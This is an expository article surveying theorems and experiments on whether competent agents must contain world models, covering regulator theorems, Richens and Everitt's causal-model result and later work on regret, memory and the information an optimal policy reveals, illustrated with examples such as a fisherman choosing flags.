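| Theorem | Main assumptions | What counts as a model | How accurate it must be |
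|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The regulator receives the exact state of the system, minimises the entropy of the outcome and has no needless randomness | A fixed response to each state | No minimum, since the response can be the same in every state |
| Harwood | As above, but the regulator receives only a signal about the system | Responses that depend only on the probabilities the signal implies | Accurate enough to give the best response, which may again be constant |
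| Wentworth | The regulator chooses optimally, stores as little as possible and may face many different games | The stored information | Exact probabilities for the system's state, if the games are varied enough |
| Internal model principle, in Wonham's version | The error falls to zero, and the outside world affects the controller only through the error | A part of the controller that follows the same rule as the source of the disturbance | An exact copy of that rule, but no model of the rest of the environment |
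| Virgo and colleagues | The world is deterministic, and the system can stay in acceptable situations forever | Beliefs that an observer can attribute to the regulator | The beliefs must include the true state, but may be as vague as the goal allows |
| Ruffini | The world and regulator are deterministic programs, and the regulator makes the output simpler | Information that the two programs share | No minimum, since a simple regulator can produce a large gap |

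## What competent behaviour reveals about the environment

A regulator with one job may need only a fixed rule, or even a constant response, so its success is weak evidence that it contains a model. Success at many jobs, or in many altered versions of the same environment, is much stronger evidence. In some cases, an observer can calculate the environment's transition probabilities from an agent's choices alone.

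### Success after the environment changes

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. A causal model describes which things influence which others, so it can predict the effect of changing one of them.

Suppose a person checks a barometer before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. This works well because the barometer falls before rain. Then the person sees a child push the needle down by hand. If they know only that low readings and rain go together, they will carry an umbrella for no reason, but if they know that air pressure moves the needle, they will ignore the reading.

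An agent's response to changes can also reveal probabilities. With the payoffs used earlier, carrying an umbrella is better when the chance of rain is above 0.25. Suppose a film crew will soak the street with artificial rain with probability q, whatever the weather, and the person knows q. If the chance of real rain is p, the chance of either kind of rain is p + q(1 − p). If the person starts carrying an umbrella when q rises above 1/6, an observer can calculate that p is 0.1.

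Richens and colleagues study agents that pursue new goals in an unchanging environment, and argue that this takes strictly less knowledge than adapting to new environments. For example, to plan for any goal involving a barometer and the weather, an agent needs to know only how likely each combination of reading and weather is after each of its actions. Those probabilities could be the same even if the needle caused the rain, so the agent can't tell from them what would happen if a child moved the needle, unless moving the needle is also one of its own actions.

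### Goals that work like bets

Richens and colleagues prove their theorem for an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent observes the whole state and can get from any state to any other. It must reach each sub-goal immediately, at the next step or eventually, and a goal can offer alternative sequences of sub-goals. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repair steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

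The theorem assumes that the agent's failure rate is at most δ on every goal up to depth n. The proof uses an either-or goal, which works like a bet for the agent, to determine how likely an action is to have a certain result.

Suppose that when a fisherman launches his boat from a beach, the current carries it to an island with probability 0.3. His goal requires him to launch it ten times. If he raises a red flag before he starts, he succeeds if the boat reaches the island at most k times. If he raises a blue flag, he succeeds if it gets there more than k times. He can't influence the current, so his chance of success depends on which flag he raises:

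| k | Chance of success with the red flag | Chance of success with the blue flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A perfect agent raises the blue flag when k is 2 or less and the red flag when k is 3 or more. An observer who tries each value of k and sees the agent switch to red at 3 can estimate the probability as 3/10.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may raise the worse flag if that flag's chance of success is at least half the better flag's. This agent could raise either flag when k is 2 or 3, but must raise the better one when k is 1 or 4. The observer will therefore see the first red flag at k = 2, 3 or 4, and estimate a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. With 100 launches, the first red flag must come between k = 28 and k = 32, so the estimate is within 0.02 of the true probability.

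### How accurate the recovered model is

The general error bound comes from how far the switch can be from the average number of successes. With N launches and a true probability P, the average is NP and the standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)). An agent can switch at a given number only if the chance of getting that many successes or fewer and the chance of getting that many or more are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of being at least t standard deviations above the average is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same limit applies below it. So the switch is at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the average.

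Each launch adds two sub-goals, one for launching the boat from the beach and one for where it goes next, and the flag adds another. A goal with N launches therefore has a depth of 2N + 1. In terms of depth, the error in the estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and n is 101, which allows 50 launches, the bound is 0.07 for a perfect agent, 0.10 for a failure rate of 0.5 and 0.22 for a failure rate of 0.9. Making the goals ten times as deep would lower the last figure to 0.07. Even an agent with a high failure rate reveals a lot if it can pursue deep enough goals, because with many launches one flag is usually almost certain to succeed and the other almost certain to fail.

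The general bound is loose because Chebyshev's inequality has to hold for every distribution. When δ is small and n is large, Richens and colleagues use a normal approximation to show that the error is on the order of δ/√n + 1/n. The first term arises because an imperfect agent can switch anywhere within a range whose width is roughly proportional to δ√n, which is then divided by the number of launches. A perfect agent has only the second term, because its switch is always within one launch of the average. With 50 launches, its error is therefore at most 0.02 instead of 0.07. If the goals become 100 times as deep, the general bound falls by a factor of 10, while a perfect agent's error falls by a factor of about 100.

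This sharper scaling doesn't apply to rare events unless the goals are very deep. If P is 0.01 and n is 101, the general bound is 0.014, which is larger than P. With 50 launches, the boat would miss the island every time with probability 0.61, so a perfect agent would raise the red flag even when k is 0. An agent that believed the island was unreachable would do the same, so an observer couldn't tell the two apart.

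### Why one-step goals reveal so little

Some agents only face goals that they must achieve with their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect record on all such goals does not let us bound any of the environment's transition probabilities.

These agents only need to know which action is best for each goal. To reach the island, the fisherman should drift rather than row whether the chances of success are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.50. The proof uses the extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Every policy is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so we can't rule any of them out by looking at the policy. Knowing that exact ties never occur wouldn't help much, since the differences between actions could still be arbitrarily small.

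### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible results in any state. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, and for each amount of experience the researchers trained ten agents on different random samples. The either-or goals asked for a certain number of successes in a row or a certain number of failures in a row. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included:

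| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

None of these agents was as competent as the theorem assumes. At every depth and with every amount of experience, they failed completely on some goals. For example, an agent that has seen an action succeed five times out of five may bet on 100 successes in a row, which would almost never happen if the true probability were 0.9. The theorem guarantees nothing when the failure rate on some goals is 1. But the procedure still worked on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agents' average regret was no more than 4%.

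Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents. After 10,000 random steps, an agent has tried each action in each state about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries leaves an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the error in the procedure's estimates.

However, each agent had an explicit model of the environment and used it to plan. The recovery procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment is good evidence that an agent's choices can reveal the model it uses. The experiment doesn't test whether agents acquire a model when nobody builds one into them.

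### Random choices and average success

The original theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* removes this assumption but requires a failure rate below 0.5. The limit is necessary because the two flags succeed with probabilities P and 1 − P, where P depends on k. Someone who chooses between them by coin toss succeeds half the time, which is at least half of the best possible result, but the choice reveals nothing about the current.

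Below that limit, the guarantee is weaker than for agents that don't randomise. With 50 launches, a true probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.4, the error is at most 0.18, compared with 0.09 under the original theorem. The same paper's proof also uses goals with only two alternatives, whereas the original either-or goal with 50 launches covers every possible order of successes and failures, about 10¹⁵ of them.

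*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the failure rate on the worst goal with average regret. The argument starts from a single bet. If an event has a probability of 0.8, an agent that bets against it 4% of the time has a regret of 3%. If the probability is 0.51, the agent can bet the wrong way about three-quarters of the time for the same regret. An agent with low average regret must therefore bet correctly most of the time, except when the two outcomes are almost equally likely.

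Nayebi then derives an upper bound on the average error in the recovered probabilities. Part of this bound is proportional to average regret and doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, so deeper goals can't make up for the agent's failures as they can in the original theorem. An agent with an average regret of 2% might handle almost every transition perfectly and fail badly on a few, and no increase in goal depth would reveal the true probabilities of those few.

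When an agent can't observe the whole state, different hidden mechanisms may produce the same observations, so an observer generally can't tell from the agent's success which mechanism is real. Nayebi instead asks whether an observer can recover the agent's predictions of its future observations. Yes-or-no bets aren't enough to recover these predictions, because an agent should bet on an event whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9.

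The answer changes if the agent can choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.72, and the agent compares it with ten lotteries whose chances of winning are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A perfect agent prefers the event to the first seven, so an observer estimates its probability as 0.7. For a perfect agent, this estimate is never off by more than 0.05. The method works even for events one step ahead. One-step goals reveal little in the original setting because they provide no known odds for comparison. Repeating the same action many times is one way to provide them.

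Nayebi also shows that even exact transition probabilities are not enough to answer some causal questions. Suppose each of two keys opens a door half the time. Perhaps exactly one of them works on any given day, or both work on the same days. The transition probabilities are the same in either case, but if one key has failed, the other would have worked in the first case and failed in the second.

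### What an agent has to remember

An agent that can't observe everything may have to remember what it saw earlier. Suppose a robot reaches a junction that looks the same whether it came from the kitchen or the garage. The charger is on the left with probability 0.9 if it came from the kitchen, and on the right with probability 0.9 if it came from the garage. A robot that doesn't remember where it came from must treat both cases alike, so if they are equally common, it finds the charger half the time. The best possible success rate is 90%, so its relative regret is about 44%.

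Nayebi proves a general version of this. If two histories call for opposite and fairly confident bets, an agent with low enough regret must have different memories after each.

The same reasoning implies that an agent facing several families of tasks must keep in memory the distinctions that each family needs. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but it doesn't require separate parts for separate tasks, because a single memory could hold all the distinctions mixed together. If a hidden condition changes which bets are best, the agent must also keep track of that condition. Nayebi compares such internal variables to emotions, though any record of the condition would meet the requirement.

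*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) studies agents that have to work in several environments without being told which one they are in. Suppose a ferry serves two bays whose entrances look the same, but the better channel is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Every good policy passes through the entrance, and choosing the better channel is worth 9 more than choosing the other, measured from the start of the voyage.

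If the pilot's average result in each bay is within 0.9 of the best possible, the theorem implies that someone who could read the pilot's memory at the entrance could name the bay correctly at least 90% of the time. The guarantee no longer holds if the allowed shortfall is 4.5, because a pilot with no memory of the bay could toss a coin at the entrance and fall short by only that much on average.

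This first result doesn't show that the pilot knows how the currents work, because one remembered landmark would be enough to identify the bay. Yamin and colleagues therefore add an assumption, that the agent's memory contains enough information to estimate the values of certain additional goals. They prove that someone could then decode approximate transition probabilities from the memory. But the assumption is very close to the conclusion. If a goal gives a reward of 1 when the ferry is at the north quay on the next step and 0 otherwise, its value is the probability of getting there, so a memory with enough information to estimate that value already contains the prediction.

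### How much one optimal policy reveals

Most agents don't have to succeed at every goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an observer learns from a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. With n states and m actions, the answer is exactly n log₂ m bits. (Here n counts states instead of sub-goals.)

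The policy assigns one of m actions to each of n states, so there are mⁿ possible policies. The observer has a prior over environments that treats all actions alike, meaning that swapping the names of the actions wouldn't change any probability. For any two policies, there is a way of swapping actions that turns every environment where the first is optimal into one where the second is. All the policies are therefore equally likely to be optimal. Ties between policies have zero probability if the reward is not the same in every state. Learning which of the mⁿ equally likely policies is optimal then provides log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

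For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. But the environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free transition parameters, since each action in each state has 20 possible results whose probabilities must add up to 1. Specifying one probability to the nearest percentage point takes between 6 and 7 bits, so 46 bits could specify only about seven of the 1,900.

A policy provides the same amount of information about the environment whether the agent discounts future rewards, maximises its total reward over a limited time or maximises its long-run average reward. The amount does depend on the observer's prior, because it equals the observer's uncertainty about the policy. With two actions, a policy normally provides 1 bit per state, but only 0.47 bits if the observer is already 90% sure, separately for each state, that the first action is best. By this measure, the driver who memorised one of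 four turns at each of 4,000 intersections would have 8,000 bits of information about the city without having a map.

Harwood and colleagues find the full number of bits even for a reward that counts only on the first step, provided the agent could start in any state. This is compatible with the proof that one-step goals put no limit on any transition probability, since the two results measure different things. Learning that drifting is better than rowing rules out half of the possible environments under a symmetric prior, but drifting could still have any probability of leading to the island, because rowing could always be worse.

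The calculation applies only to optimal policies that don't randomise and depend only on the current state. How much a slightly suboptimal policy reveals is an open question.

### A model implied by behaviour and a model used in planning

Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could in principle store the answers in a table. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and result. With 50 tries for each, k can take 51 values, so a table of 102,000 first moves would cover all the either-or goals. An observer could estimate every transition probability from this table, although the agent would look up only one entry at a time.

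Like the driver who memorised turns, this agent would have to relearn many of its answers if the environment changed. It also couldn't use its table to work out how to pursue a goal the table doesn't cover.

Richens and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent's internal activity must also encode the world model, because the policy is a function of that activity. This is true of its activity across all the goals it might receive, but its activity while pursuing one goal only has to determine the actions for that goal. The observer has to pose many hypothetical goals and combine the answers, so the complete model might never be present in the agent at any one time.

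Limited memory is a better argument that general agents use something like a model. The number of goals grows extremely quickly with depth, so a real agent couldn't store a separate answer for each one. It has to calculate its answers from something smaller, and 1,900 transition parameters would be small enough. But the conclusion that it uses a model doesn't follow from the theorem, which puts no limit on memory, and the agent might calculate its answers in some other compact way.

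Experiments on internal signals can give more direct evidence. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi network's position signal, the network's next turn usually changed to match. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to a changed signal almost assumes that it has a causal model. But these tests can fail, as one did when Beckmann and colleagues inserted the signal of a random intersection, so a success is still informative.

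The behavioural method works when nobody can inspect the agent's internals, and the same procedure applies to every agent that meets the assumptions. Richens and colleagues suggest using it to check whether the plans of capable AI agents are safe. An observer who halved the range of possible values of k with each question would need about six questions for each of the 2,000 probabilities in their 20-state environment. A complete list of states is rarely available outside such small environments.

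### Whether the goals are prediction questions in disguise

Harwood and colleagues object that the goals in the theorem feel unnatural, and that success at them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. The flag example supports this objection. Asking the fisherman to choose a flag amounts to asking whether the boat will probably reach the island more than k times. If he answers correctly for every k, it isn't surprising that an observer can work out the probability.

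Richens and colleagues describe the goals as simple either-or navigation tasks, written in a logical language that AI researchers commonly use for instructions. The maintenance robot is their most convincing example, because choosing between making a repair and finding an engineer is an ordinary decision that depends on which is more likely to succeed. Their proof uses only a small set of goals, and they expect that other sets would also work.

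The theorem still isn't trivial, because nobody asks the agent for a probability and the proof has to show that its choices determine one even when it often fails. But one decision about a repair reveals only which of two chances is larger, and only roughly if the agent is imperfect. To recover a probability to within 0.02, an observer needs a series of finely graded alternatives that the robot would probably never face at work. A robot could be excellent at repairs without being good at these bets. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. For the same reason, a model that suits only a few goals can be value equivalent to the truth and still be inaccurate.

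The required competence is also demanding in other ways. The agent has to raise the flag before the first launch, so it can't begin by testing the current. A single complete failure on any goal makes the guarantee empty. The experiment and Nayebi's result make this problem less serious, since competence on average is enough for accuracy on average, but the agent still has to choose well on the goals that test each probability. The theorem also excludes permanent mistakes, such as losing a boat for good, because it assumes that the agent can always return to any state.

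### Whether learnability limits general ability

Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to generalise to a wide range of tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. If an accurate model of an environment can't be learned from data, no training method can guarantee good results there on all deep goals.

This is right for goals like those in the theorem. Suppose the fisherman has seen 20 launches, six of which reached the island. This evidence favours a probability of 0.3 over 0.2 by less than two to one. He must choose a flag for 100 launches, with k equal to 25. If the probability is 0.3, the blue flag succeeds 84% of the time and the red flag 16%. If it is 0.2, the blue flag succeeds 9% of the time and the red flag 91%. Whichever flag he raises, he will fail more than 80% of the time in one of the two cases, and no amount of intelligence would change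 that without more evidence.

This problem comes from not knowing the probabilities, not from randomness alone. An agent can't predict the flips of a fair coin, but it can learn that the coin is fair, and knowing that is enough to do as well as possible.

The limit is much weaker for an agent that can learn as it acts. If the fisherman could launch the boat a few hundred times before raising a flag, he would almost always choose well. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will need to learn some things this way in environments that are hard to model beforehand, and note that they are then limited by how fast they can interact with the environment. An agent may not get the chance to learn from a permanent mistake.

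Many goals also don't depend on the parts of the environment that are hard to learn. A thermostat can keep a room warm without a weather forecast, but predicting how often the heater will come on that night would require one.

Richens and colleagues also claim that their theorem removes a key motivation for model-free training, in which an agent learns what to do without learning an explicit model. The theorem does show that a general agent cannot do well at all these goals without acquiring the information in a model, but it does not show the easiest way to acquire that information. Training a policy directly might still take less computation than training a separate model and then planning with it, even if an observer could recover the same transition probabilities from both agents.
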